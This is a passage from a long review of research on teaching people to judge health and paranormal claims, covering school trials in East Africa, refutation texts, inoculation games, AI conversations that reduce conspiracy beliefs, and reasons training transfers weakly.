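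The following table gives the percentage of participants who passed. The tests and pass marks differed, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Participants | Pass mark | Trained, at first | Untrained, at first | Trained, a year later | Untrained, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary students, three countries | 9 of 18 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 28.7 |
| Primary school children, Uganda | 13 of 24 | 69.0 | 26.8 | 80.1 | 51.5 |
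| Parents, Uganda | 11 of 18 | 70.5 | 37.7 | 47.2 | 39.5 |

In the primary schools, the trained children's pass rate was higher after a year than at first, but the untrained children's almost doubled without any lessons, so the difference between the groups shrank from 42 to 29 percentage points. Nsangi and colleagues report larger adjusted differences, 49.8 and 39.5 points, because they calculated them from odds ratios. They considered whether the untrained children had learned from taking the test, matured or become better readers, and found none of these explanations likely. Whatever the cause, it probably helped the trained children too, so their higher pass rate is not evidence that the lessons became more effective with time.

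Many more children missed the test in this trial than in the later ones. After a year, only 62 percent of the children enrolled in the trained schools and 45 percent of those in the control schools took it. Nsangi and colleagues suspect that teachers who had given the lessons tried harder to bring their pupils to the test. If the extra missing children in the control schools were among the best, the trained children's average score would be only 6.4 points higher instead of 16.7. This worst case is improbable because weaker pupils are more likely to miss a test, but the size of the effect is less certain than in the secondary schools.

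The parents' advantage fell from 33 points to 8. Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice might have preserved it, since the children had discussed the principles and done exercises, while the parents had mainly listened. But the parents were also much older and had less schooling than the secondary students would have by the end, so the comparison doesn't show whether practice made the difference.

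The primary school test included one principle that the lessons had not covered: an outcome may be associated with a treatment without being caused by it. After a year, 36 percent of trained children answered both questions on this principle correctly, compared with 27 percent of untrained children. The training therefore helped with a new principle, but less than half as much as with the 12 it covered, on which the trained children's lead averaged about 20 points. The new principle is also closely related to two that the children had studied, on personal experience and the need for comparison.

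### Misunderstanding, conflict and distrust

A lesson can teach some students the opposite of what the teacher meant, but researchers rarely look for such harm. The systematic review *Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople's critical thinking about health choices* covered 35 reports of such teaching, and researchers had assessed a possible adverse effect in only one. In the secondary school trials, about half of the trained teachers said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on the unreliable claims the lessons used as examples.

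Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025), in *Participants’ experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention*, analysed interviews with students, teachers and parents in all three countries. The lessons had given "toothpaste cures pimples" as an example of an unreliable claim, but one student went home and tried it. Another student used to hold burns in cold water, which is good first aid, but believed the lessons had taught that flour or egg yolk would heal them, a claim that did not appear in the teaching materials. A third had concluded that charcoal is worth taking for a stomach complaint if many people say it works, the opposite of what the lessons taught about widely used treatments.

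The interviews show that a student can remember an example but forget why the teacher chose it, though they cannot show how common such mistakes were. Teachers may therefore need to repeat that an example is false.

The lessons also led to arguments. Between 77 and 85 percent of trained students said they had challenged teachers, adults at home or other students because of what they had learned, and between 14 and 20 percent described the experience as bad or very bad. Two students told interviewers that disagreements with their parents had ended in beatings. Many of the arguments were about herbal or traditional remedies.

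Lessons that teach children to question claims might make them distrust doctors and nurses. Oxman and colleagues looked for harmful distrust and found no sign of it, but some of their interviews describe cases close to it. One teacher had trouble persuading students to take painkillers that a hospital had prescribed, because the lessons had made them wary of taking painkillers too often. One student worried that they might refuse a useful medicine because the reasons given for it were weak.

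A teacher in Rwanda reported no longer believing everything a health worker said. But in *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, Mugisha, Oxman and colleagues (2024) also found that some students had started going to health services instead of using herbal remedies, because they thought researchers had tested the treatments offered there. The lessons increased these students' trust in medicine, which the researchers had not intended.

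A year after the lessons in the primary school trial, children recalled the last treatment claim they had heard and said how sure they were that it was true. About 28 percent of trained children doubted the claim because they thought the reason behind it was not good, compared with 19 percent of untrained children. Twenty percent of trained children were very sure of the claim because they thought the reason was good, compared with 25 percent of untrained children.

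Nsangi and colleagues also checked whether each child's confidence in a claim matched the basis for it, and trained children scored 7.6 points higher. But the scoring favoured doubt. Doubt was the only correct answer when a claim rested on personal experience or an expert's word, and it was also accepted when a claim rested on a research study. A child who rejected a nurse's sound advice would have scored as well as one who rejected a seller's misleading story, so this measure can't distinguish discernment from general suspicion.

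### Claims that students met outside class

The best test of whether the secondary students used the principles outside class came a year after the lessons. The researchers chose ten students at random from each school and asked them to recall, on a form called a diary, a health claim they had come across in the past week. The students had to say what the claim recommended, what effect it promised and what it was based on, then judge how reliable it was and decide whether to follow it. Two people in each country scored the answers independently.

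Students who failed one step were not counted at later steps. The table shows how many students completed each step, as a number and as a percentage of all students who filled in the form.

| Step | Trained (1,234 students) | Untrained (1,251 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the recommended action | 873 (71%) | 781 (62%) |
| Identified the promised effect | 781 (63%) | 725 (58%) |
| Identified the basis of the claim | 462 (37%) | 370 (30%) |
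| Judged its reliability correctly | 285 (23%) | 155 (12%) |

Chesire and colleagues emphasise the last step. Among students who reached it, trained students were more likely to judge the claim correctly, by an adjusted 16.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 23.7). That comparison leaves out most of the students, and the trained and untrained students who remain may differ in other ways. Among all students, 23 percent of those with training judged a claim correctly from start to finish, nearly double the 12 percent of those without it.

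Students recorded claims from their own lives in the diaries, not claims chosen by the researchers, so the diaries are better evidence of transfer than the multiple-choice test. They also provide evidence on the second link in the chain, recognising the problem outside class. But the form included an instruction to look for a claim and questions about its basis, so students did not have to notice unprompted that a claim needed checking. Trained students also knew the vocabulary from the lessons, and the researchers had not validated the questions or the scoring.

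Trained and untrained students differed much less in their decisions than in their judgments. When they explained whether they would follow the advice, 42 percent of trained students and 34 percent of untrained students mentioned the reliability of the claim. Personal experience remained by far the most common reason. Among the students whose answers the researchers analysed for this, 84 percent of trained students and 90 percent of untrained students relied on it, although one of the nine principles warns against doing so. Both differences could be due to chance.

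The lessons changed students' intentions more than their reasons, at least among the older students. After a year, the share of older students who said they would find out whether a claim was based on a study comparing treatments was 10 percentage points higher in trained schools. In the primary schools, the difference on the same question was 11 points at the end of the term, but after a year it was under 3 points and no longer significant. When asked whether they had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard, 54 percent of trained primary school children and 49 percent of untrained children said yes, a difference that is again compatible with no effect.

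None of the trials measured belief in particular remedies, so they provide no direct evidence on the third link, the weakening of unwarranted beliefs. The evidence on behaviour is all self-reported. In the secondary schools, 88 percent of trained students said they had used the lessons a little or a lot, but the researchers did not ask untrained students this question, and the trained students may have wanted to please them. In the Kenyan interviews, nearly every student could describe using a principle, but it was almost always one of the same three: weighing advantages against disadvantages, doubting personal experience, and not assuming that new or expensive treatments are better.

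Some of the accounts describe what the researchers hoped for. A Ugandan student met a man selling herbs mixed with clay that supposedly prevent cancer. The student asked how he knew this without comparing them with other medicines, got no good answer and didn't buy them. Ssenyonga and colleagues quote the student's belief that the lessons prevented the purchase, but one person's account isn't enough to tell whether they did.

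To find out whether the lessons change behaviour, researchers would have to compare how many trained and untrained people buy or use a product that many of them would otherwise have taken. In the podcast trial, only 2 percent of untrained parents and 3 percent of trained parents said a year later that they commonly went to alternative practitioners. With so few users, even a very effective podcast could not have produced a visible fall in use.

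## Refuting particular claims and warning people in advance

Telling people that a remedy doesn't work, and explaining why, is a more direct way to talk them out of it than teaching them to reason. Researchers have tested this approach with short texts, stage shows, games and conversations. Some of these refute a claim after people have heard it (debunking), and others warn people beforehand (prebunking). Both methods can lower belief in the claims they address, usually by a modest amount.

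Refutations and warnings also provide a benchmark for general training. A leaflet on homeopathy takes five minutes to read, while a course in critical thinking takes months. If both lower belief in homeopathy equally, the course is worth the extra time only if its students also judge other remedies more accurately, including ones that nobody has explained to them.

### How a refutation text works

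A refutation text states a common false belief, explicitly says it is wrong, and gives the correct account, usually with an explanation. For the woman with the cold, it might read: "Many people who feel better a week after taking a homeopathic remedy think it cured their cold. It did not. Most colds clear up in about a week with or without treatment." An ordinary informative text would contain only the last sentence.

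Readers who see only the correction may not notice that it contradicts what they believe. In the Spanish coin-toss experiments, most people knew that untreated patients recover naturally but still gave the drug some credit when treated patients got better. A refutation text brings the false belief and the correction to mind together, so readers can compare them. The old belief stays in memory, but readers are more likely to think of the correction as well when the subject next comes up.

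*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with another text on the same subject. Readers of the refutation texts had more accurate beliefs afterwards (Hedges' *g* = 0.37, 95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47). The average reader of a refutation text had more accurate beliefs than about 64 percent of the comparison readers. Ten of the studies also measured false beliefs, which were weaker among readers of the refutation texts by a similar amount (*g* = 0.38).

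The comparison readers had also read about the subject, so 0.37 is roughly the effect of naming and rejecting the false belief, beyond that of ordinary information. But results varied widely, and Danielson and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.53 and 1.26. They examined 26 features of the studies, including the topic, the readers' level of education and the delay before the test, and none explained the variation.

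Many of the texts corrected mistakes about physics or the seasons, which people have little reason to defend. The effect was not detectably smaller for controversial subjects such as vaccination and evolution. But refutation texts had no significant effect on attitudes in the seven studies that measured them (0.08). A reader may accept that a vaccine is safe and still dislike the idea of having it.

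Psychologists used to worry that repeating a false claim to refute it would make people believe it more. Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that these backfire effects are rare and small. They can still happen to individuals, like the student in the East African trials who tried toothpaste on pimples at home.

It is less clear how long the effects of refutation last. Danielson and colleagues describe one study in which a text about autism myths worked at first but then lost its effect, and another in which refutation texts still had an advantage six months later.

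A refutation may also change very little besides the belief it addresses. Someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines do not cause infertility may remember this as an isolated fact and understand no more about viruses or fertility. General training could make up for a weaker effect on each belief by affecting more beliefs.

As a rough calculation, suppose that training lowers belief in every false claim by 0.15 standard deviations, the generous estimate based on the surveys, and that refutation lowers belief by 0.37 but only in the claims it covers. Refutation would then have to cover about 40 percent of the false claims a person meets to match training's average effect (0.15 ÷ 0.37). If training lowers belief by only 0.05, 14 percent would be enough. The 0.37 comes largely from tests of school science, so the true figures for remedies could be quite different.

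### A fake psychic and a tarot reading

People often believe in psychics because of something they have seen, and a text may not explain it away. In *Experiencing misinformation*, Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022) therefore staged a psychic demonstration for about 225 students, mostly aged 16 or 17, who were visiting Goldsmiths, University of London. The experimenter introduced a magician named Cyril as a psychic who had passed most of the university's preliminary tests.

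Cyril first pretended to guess the colours five volunteers had chosen on a die that secretly transmitted the answers to him. He got one wrong on purpose to make the act more convincing. Then he claimed to contact the dead father of a young woman in the audience, calling him Zack instead of Jack. The woman was an accomplice, and she became more and more emotional as he went on.

Before the show, the students had read one of three randomly assigned sets of instructions. One group read nothing about the performer. A second group read that he was a magician with no psychic ability. The third group also read that he would do his tricks using accomplices, an electronic die and vague statements that fit almost anyone. All the students rated their belief in psychic powers before and after the show, using items from Tobacyk's scale.

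Belief rose by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale among students who had received no warning, and by about 0.2 points among those who knew only that Cyril was a magician. The second rise narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.054). The general warning may have helped a little, but it did not reliably prevent the rise. Belief did not change significantly among students who knew the methods.

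The general warning did not explain what students saw. A person who knows that Cyril is a magician but can't imagine how he learned the father's name may still wonder whether he has a real gift. The same could be true of a remedy. A warning that "this product is unproven" does not explain why the woman's cold went away, but the fact that colds usually clear up on their own does.

In a second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues put on the show for 125 psychology students and then revealed the tricks. Belief in psychic powers fell significantly, whether or not the students had read about the methods beforehand. A week later, it was still lower among the 78 students who answered again.

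This result is less impressive than it sounds. The students first rated their beliefs after the show, which had raised belief in the first experiment, so part of the later fall may only have undone that rise. All the students learned how the tricks worked, so there was no comparison group to show how far belief would have fallen anyway. They also knew what the researchers thought of psychics when they filled in the second questionnaire.

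The fall extended beyond Cyril, since the questions were about psychic powers in general, such as mind reading and predicting the future. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the students came to doubt related phenomena because they had discovered how easily they had been fooled. But Cyril had pretended to demonstrate mind reading and contact with the dead, and the experiment does not show that students also became more sceptical of homeopathy.

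Blanc's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Toulouse, *Développement de méthodes d'intervention contre l'adhésion aux croyances paranormales*, tested both debunking and prebunking. In the debunking experiment, a tarot reading was followed by a message meant to stop people from attributing it to the paranormal. The message reduced paranormal belief, but its effect depended on people's style of thinking and how much they had believed beforehand. A leaflet may therefore affect convinced believers and curious readers differently.

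For the prebunking experiments, Blanc designed an online game, *Paragames*, that introduced players to the mechanisms that make paranormal claims persuasive. Players then rated paranormal information as less reliable and felt more confident in their judgments. The lower ratings could reflect either better judgment or more doubt about everything, and greater confidence helps only if the judgments are right.

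### Inoculation and the dispute over games

Psychologists call this kind of advance warning inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. People first see a weakened example of a misleading argument, together with a rebuttal, so that they recognise and resist the full version later. An inoculation can deal with a single claim, such as an expected rumour about a vaccine, or with a technique, such as quoting a fake expert or picking only the favourable data.

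A technique can appear in many different claims, so this second form comes close to general training. To inoculate people against testimonials, researchers might show them an advertisement in which three customers praise a sugar pill for their colds, then explain that the seller chose the happiest customers and that their colds would have gone away anyway. Someone who understood this could apply it to testimonials for a magnetic bracelet. The regular lessons in the East African schools taught much the same principle, but with more practice.

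Inoculation has produced some of the largest effects on conspiracy beliefs. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Banas and Miller in which pointing out a conspiracy theory's factual errors in advance lowered belief by a *d* of 1.31, and pointing out its logical fallacies lowered it by 0.91. However, both effects concern the same theory that the inoculation had prepared people for.

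The inoculation also protected participants less, by a *d* of 0.58, when they learned beforehand that it was an attempt to influence them. A reduction of that size would still leave part of the original effect, although O'Mahony and colleagues conclude that such a warning makes inoculation useless.

Inoculation has reached a wide audience through games such as *Bad News*, in which players pose as producers of fake news and practise their techniques. Early evaluations found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Critics asked whether players had learned to tell true headlines from false ones or had become more suspicious of all headlines.

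Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such judgments, can separate the two. Its usual measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart is *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(share of false headlines called false) − *z*(share of true headlines called false)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The following figures are invented.

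| Player | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| After the game, if only more suspicious | 84% | 48% | 1.04 |
| After the game, if more discerning | 84% | 30% | 1.52 |

In both cases the player catches 84 percent of the false headlines after the game. But the suspicious player now also rejects nearly half of the true ones, so her *d*′ has not improved.

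In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used a related method to reanalyse earlier experiments on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart.

Supporters of inoculation replied with new tests. In 2024 Leder and colleagues, who included developers of the games, found that players did become more discerning when they completed an exercise with feedback on their answers after the game. The following year, Simchon and colleagues, who also included prominent supporters of the method, pooled 33 inoculation experiments and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more doubtful in general.

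These results do not necessarily contradict the criticism, since the pooled experiments covered more than the two games. Inoculation can probably improve discernment, but a game may need to show players when they have wrongly rejected something true. Feedback may also have helped the Pittsburgh players, who outperformed people who had only watched a video. However, the inoculation tests mostly used news headlines and social media posts, so they provide little evidence of how players would judge a testimonial for a remedy.

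### Two verdicts on conspiracy beliefs

Reviews of research on conspiracy beliefs compare refutation with general training more directly, but they disagree about how well any method works. O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and 48 comparisons. They concluded that most methods don't work and that teaching critical thinking, or putting people in an analytical frame of mind, works best. Rebuttals that people read after encountering a conspiracy theory had small effects (*d* mostly between 0.1 and 0.4).

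The favourable verdict on teaching critical thinking is based on one course, "Science and Nonsense" at Fresno, for which the review reports a *d* of 1.07. Dyer and Hall's conversion formula inflated that figure, and the actual fall was only 0.46 standard deviations. Even this smaller fall can't be attributed to critical thinking alone, because the teachers also criticised particular false claims.

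The evidence that an analytical frame of mind helps is no broader, as it comes from four experiments in a single paper, with values of *d* from 0.34 to 0.49. In some of them, participants read text in a hard-to-read font, which was supposed to make them think harder. O'Mahony and colleagues note that other researchers failed to replicate the effect of such fonts on careful reading.

In the review by O'Mahony and colleagues, the largest single effect came from inoculation, not from teaching critical thinking. They recommend both, and acknowledge that nearly all the studies measured belief only in the short term. The mixed results of the later experiment at their university support a more cautious reading.

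A larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, covers 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.16, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.12 to 0.20. With an effect this size, the average person who received an intervention believes in conspiracy theories less strongly than about 56 percent of people who did not. The results varied a great deal, and 82 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias.

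According to the meta-analysis, interventions could achieve effects above 0.3 if they followed several recommendations, such as checking the facts behind a conspiracy theory and tailoring the content to what people believe. This favours specific refutation over general advice. But few studies tested long-term effects, so a tailored rebuttal may lose its advantage over time.

An average of 0.16 is also hard to interpret when the studies have little in common. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) makes this objection to a different meta-analysis, on correcting false claims about science. That analysis found a nonsignificant average effect of 0.11 and concluded that corrections had generally failed. Simmons points out that it had averaged two opposite measures, how far a correction lowered a false belief and how much of the belief remained.

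Suppose a false report raises belief in a remedy from 30 to 70 points and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than before the report. An analyst who records these results as +20 and −20 gets an average of zero, even though the correction undid half of the report's effect. When Simmons separated the two measures, corrections lowered belief by an average of 0.48. He warns against relying on this number too, because the studies still differ too much.

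The conspiracy meta-analysis does not necessarily contain the same mistake. But O'Mahony and colleagues found interventions as different as ridicule, hard-to-read fonts and a semester of lectures. A teacher can't predict what a particular lesson will achieve from an average over such a mixture. She would learn more from the few studies that resemble her plan.

### Tailored conversations and claims nobody discussed

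Language models can answer each person's own reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which features of the conversations mattered. In one experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about something else. A single tailored message retained about 79 percent of the effect. In another experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points after the usual conversation but by 3.8 when the model had instructions to persuade without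 facts or arguments. The conversations therefore seem to work mainly as refutation texts written for one reader. Most of this research concerns conspiracy theories, but PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people could also choose a pseudoscientific idea, such as an unconventional theory of disease. The conversations lowered belief whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI. This suggests that tailored rebuttals could work for health claims too, though a sample that mixes conspiracy theories with pseudoscience is weak evidence about any particular remedy.

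Refutation would be a stronger alternative to general training if it also weakened beliefs that nobody had discussed. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* reports that the 2024 conversations lowered belief in unrelated falsehoods. This is some evidence that the effect spreads, but people who have just lost an argument about one conspiracy theory may doubt others without having become better at judging evidence.

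In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested that skill directly. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed the same items with an AI model and judged them again, then judged new items without help.

The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points, but people did not get better at judging items by themselves. At the start of the last session, before any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the new items they judged right after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fake ones.

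Rani and colleagues suspect that people had come to depend on the AI, though tiredness may also have contributed. The study had no group that judged the same items without ever using the AI, so it can't show that the conversations caused the decline. Still, participants discussed a dozen news items with an AI over a month without becoming noticeably better at judging new ones alone.

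## Why training carries over so weakly

Lessons in reasoning usually improve people's answers to questions that resemble the lesson, but have much less effect on unfamiliar problems and on what people believe. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical thinking in higher education, similarly reports that teaching within a subject helps students with similar tasks, but that getting them to apply what they learned to very different tasks remains difficult.

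Training may carry over weakly because people don't notice that a rule applies or lack the facts they need to apply it. They may also think that only other people need the rule, or use it to defend what they already believe. Some beliefs may rest on something other than reasoning, such as having felt better after a treatment. These explanations are compatible, but each predicts that a different change to the training would help.

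### Noticing that a rule applies

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups along many roads at once. Participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 30 percent of people who had read the story found this answer unprompted, but about three-quarters found it after a hint that the story might help. Many people had the knowledge they needed but did not think of using it. *Testing Enhances the Transfer of Learning* (Carpenter, 2012) uses this step from a military to a medical problem as an example of far transfer.

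If the main obstacle is that people don't recognise when a lesson applies, reminders should help a great deal, and transfer should become rarer as new cases look less like the lesson. But a case can differ from a lesson in many ways. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci distinguish nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what a person carries over: the kind of skill, how it should change performance, and how much the person has to remember unaided. The other six concern how the new setting differs from the old one.

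The table below applies those six to a student who has done a written class exercise on whether a cold remedy works. The cases and times are invented.

| Dimension | Horoscope | Supplement advertisement | Meditation retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personality and the future | Still medicine | Feelings and spiritual growth |
| Place | At home | In a pharmacy | At a retreat centre |
| Time since the lesson | One day | Six months | Five years |
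| Purpose | Amusement | Deciding what to buy | Feeling better |
| Company | Alone | Alone or with a seller | A teacher and other meditators |
| Form | Short text | Text and pictures | Talks, silence and bodily sensations |

The advertisement is closest to the exercise in subject, and the horoscope is closest in time. The retreat is far from the exercise in every respect. Nobody there hands the student a claim and asks her to evaluate it, and she may also have to separate good claims from bad ones. Research supports some of the claimed benefits of meditation, such as less anxiety, but not a teacher's claim to cleanse the student's energy.

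The taxonomy does not predict how much each difference will weaken transfer. Barnett and Ceci argue that a single average effect for far transfer makes no sense, because studies change different things between training and test. Fong and colleagues' telephone survey, for example, moved the test out of the classroom and disguised its purpose, but took place during the statistics course. The Spanish test with dangerous aliens came six months after the workshop and had a new story, but was still recognisable as a test.

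*Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) reports two Dutch experiments designed to find the step at which transfer fails. The analyses included 188 and 97 students. Students watched a 15-minute video about judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even when it sounds wrong, and then practised with feedback. In one later question, the premises were that a country that develops a vaccine against a virus has a higher risk of that virus, and that the Netherlands had developed one against HIV. These premises imply that the Netherlands has a higher risk of HIV, however implausible that is.

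The test of far transfer used puzzles about checking a rule. In one, students had to check whether doctors perform an autopsy whenever there are signs of an unnatural death. The right choice was to read the files of someone who had died an unnatural death and someone who had not had an autopsy, since only these could show that the rule was false. The number puzzle in the Spanish workshop also requires people to look for a case that could refute their idea.

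In the first experiment, average scores rose from 42 to 65 percent of the maximum on problems like those in the lesson, and from 25 to 61 percent on similar problems presented as short news items. Scores on the rule-checking puzzles rose from 17 to 35 percent. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice with the test may explain part of these gains.

For the news items and the puzzles, the researchers divided students at random into four groups. The first got no help. The second read that the rules from the lesson were relevant, the third also had to write down the rules they remembered, and the fourth received the rules on paper. No form of help made a significant difference in either experiment. *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* concludes that the students probably had trouble applying the rules rather than recognising that they were relevant.

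That conclusion holds only for people who know they are taking a test. These students had just watched a video about the rules, so they hardly needed a reminder. The first experiment also had only a 47 percent chance of detecting a small benefit. Students who remembered more of the rules did better on the news items (*r* = 0.41). Together with Gick and Holyoak's results, the study suggests that a reminder helps people who have not noticed the connection but does little for those who cannot apply the rule.

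Long lists of biases probably make it harder to recognize the relevant one. Caulfield (2020), in *Memorizing Lists of Cognitive Biases Won't Help*, ridicules the advice to bookmark a list of more than 200. He thinks knowing about biases is useful for understanding an error after someone has made it. To prevent an error, a person would have to pick the right bias from the list while looking at the misleading case.

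Teaching a few rules and practising them on mixed cases, as in the two-step training in Florida, should make this choice easier. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, describe an experiment in which people learned painters' styles better when the artists' works were alternated than when they were grouped by artist. Mixing may direct attention to what distinguishes one category from another. Testing also helps. In an experiment Carpenter describes, people who had answered questions about the wings of bats and birds could say more about an aircraft with bat-like wings than people who had only reread the text. However, earlier Dutch experiments tried both mixed practice and repeated testing on biased reasoning, and neither produced far transfer.

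### Knowing enough about the subject

Suppose an advertisement reports that people who took turmeric capsules in a randomised trial had 30 percent less of a certain protein in their blood than people who took a placebo. A student who has learned to look for a comparison will find one here. She can't recognise the possible problem unless she also knows whether having less of that protein makes people healthier, which she can't learn from a general rule.

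Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, argued in a 2007 article that critical thinking is hard to teach because it depends on knowledge of the subject. Teachers can tell students to look at a question from several sides, but students who know little about the question will not know what the other sides are. If he is right, teaching someone how colds develop should help her judge cold remedies but do little to help her judge arthritis bracelets.

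Practice can produce impressive but very narrow skills. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a student who, after a huge amount of practice, could repeat very long strings of digits. When researchers tested him with letters, he could repeat only about seven. He was a keen runner and had memorised many of the digits as running times, which didn't work for letters. *Transfer*, a review for life sciences teachers, reports that even within one biology course, students struggle to apply what they know about chromosomes from cell division to gene expression.

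The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the word "mindware" for the rules, procedures and other learned knowledge that people need to reason well. Someone who has never learned why a control group matters has a gap in her mindware. But people also learn beliefs that make their reasoning worse, such as the idea that natural substances cannot do harm. A lesson on control groups fills the gap without removing the false belief. John Eigenauer proposes teaching mindware directly, which Dwyer describes as giving people small units of knowledge for particular kinds of situations.

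Some survey evidence supports this explanation. For example, in the Spanish survey, analytic people were more sceptical of psychology myths only if they had heard a rebuttal. But knowing the relevant fact is not always enough. Most people in the Spanish coin-toss experiments knew about natural recovery and still judged the useless drug somewhat effective. Researchers could test the explanation directly by teaching one group the rule, a second the facts about an illness and a third both, then comparing how the groups judge remedies for that illness and for a different one.

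Individual cases cannot show why training carries over so weakly. *Giving Debiasing Away* (Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, 2009) mentions Arthur Schawlow, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who believed in facilitated communication. In this discredited method, a helper supports the hand of a person with autism who seems to be typing messages. A physicist may lack the knowledge to judge such a method, but Schawlow also had a strong reason to hope it worked, because his son was autistic.

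### Seeing bias in other people

A person may know a rule and the relevant facts but think that only others need them. If this bias blind spot limits training, intelligence should offer little protection, and people with a larger blind spot should learn less.

*Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) tested the first prediction in two studies. Participants read descriptions of classic biases, such as anchoring, and rated how prone they and other people were to each. For many of the biases, they rated themselves as less prone than other people. This gap, the bias blind spot, was no smaller in people with higher cognitive ability and, if anything, was slightly larger.

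West and colleagues also gave participants the corresponding bias problems, and those without a blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases. This suggests that able people are not just being accurate when they rate themselves as less biased than average. Admitting that one is as biased as everyone else is evidently not enough to prevent mistakes. The studies involved no training, though, so they do not show that the blind spot stops people from using what they learn.

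Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing that. Their questionnaire measured individual differences in the blind spot, and people with a larger one benefited less from training against a different bias and were more likely to ignore advice. But the Spanish trainee teachers learned to judge a useless drug about equally well whether or not the instructors had first fooled them. If the blind spot were the main obstacle to learning, showing them their own gullibility should have made more difference.

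The bias blind spot may do more harm after the lesson, when nobody else is checking. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) discusses advice that doctors exercise "constant vigilance" over their own thinking. The researchers who gave this advice also report widespread pessimism about whether debiasing is feasible. To follow the advice, doctors must notice their own errors. A fixed procedure avoids this problem. For example, a pharmacist who always asks how long a complaint usually lasts does not first have to suspect that she is biased.

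### Using skill to defend a belief

*Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, goes further and argues that training can make some people worse. It dates from April 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a later discussion on LessWrong. The argument has three steps:

1. People look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike than in arguments they like.
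2. A list of biases supplies objections that one can raise against almost anyone.
3. Someone who learns the list may therefore reject more of the evidence against her beliefs and end up further from the truth.

A believer in homeopathy who has learned about confirmation bias can dismiss every unfavourable trial by saying that the researchers found what they expected. She may not ask whether her own expectations led her to credit homeopathy for her recoveries. Yudkowsky describes a man who learned that experts are overconfident, dismissed them as untrustworthy, and then made an elaborate and doubtful forecast of his own. Yudkowsky still teaches people about overconfidence, but he tries to warn them about one-sided scepticism first.

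The essay's evidence consists of such anecdotes and one set of experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006). They gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent more time on opposing arguments, and preferred to read sources that agreed with them. These tendencies were stronger among students with firm opinions and those who knew more about politics.

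These results support the first step of the argument but only indirectly support the other two, because Taber and Lodge measured knowledge of politics, not knowledge of biases. Later work also casts doubt on their finding that balanced arguments made opinions more extreme. In three survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that unwelcome evidence strengthened people's original views.

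People can misuse any knowledge in this way, so the argument needs a reason why biases are special. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that it is much easier to accuse an opponent of a relevant-sounding bias than to misuse mathematics in the same way. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that trained people do it. Researchers could test this by asking trained and untrained people to rate equally weak arguments for and against their own views. If Yudkowsky is right, training will mainly lower ratings of the arguments people dislike. The closest evidence so far suggests otherwise, since the game and video tested by Morewedge and colleagues made people less inclined to see bias only in others, at least on a questionnaire.

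Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) ran a better-known test of whether people use skill to defend their opinions, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. More than a thousand Americans studied a table of results. In one version, the numbers came from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

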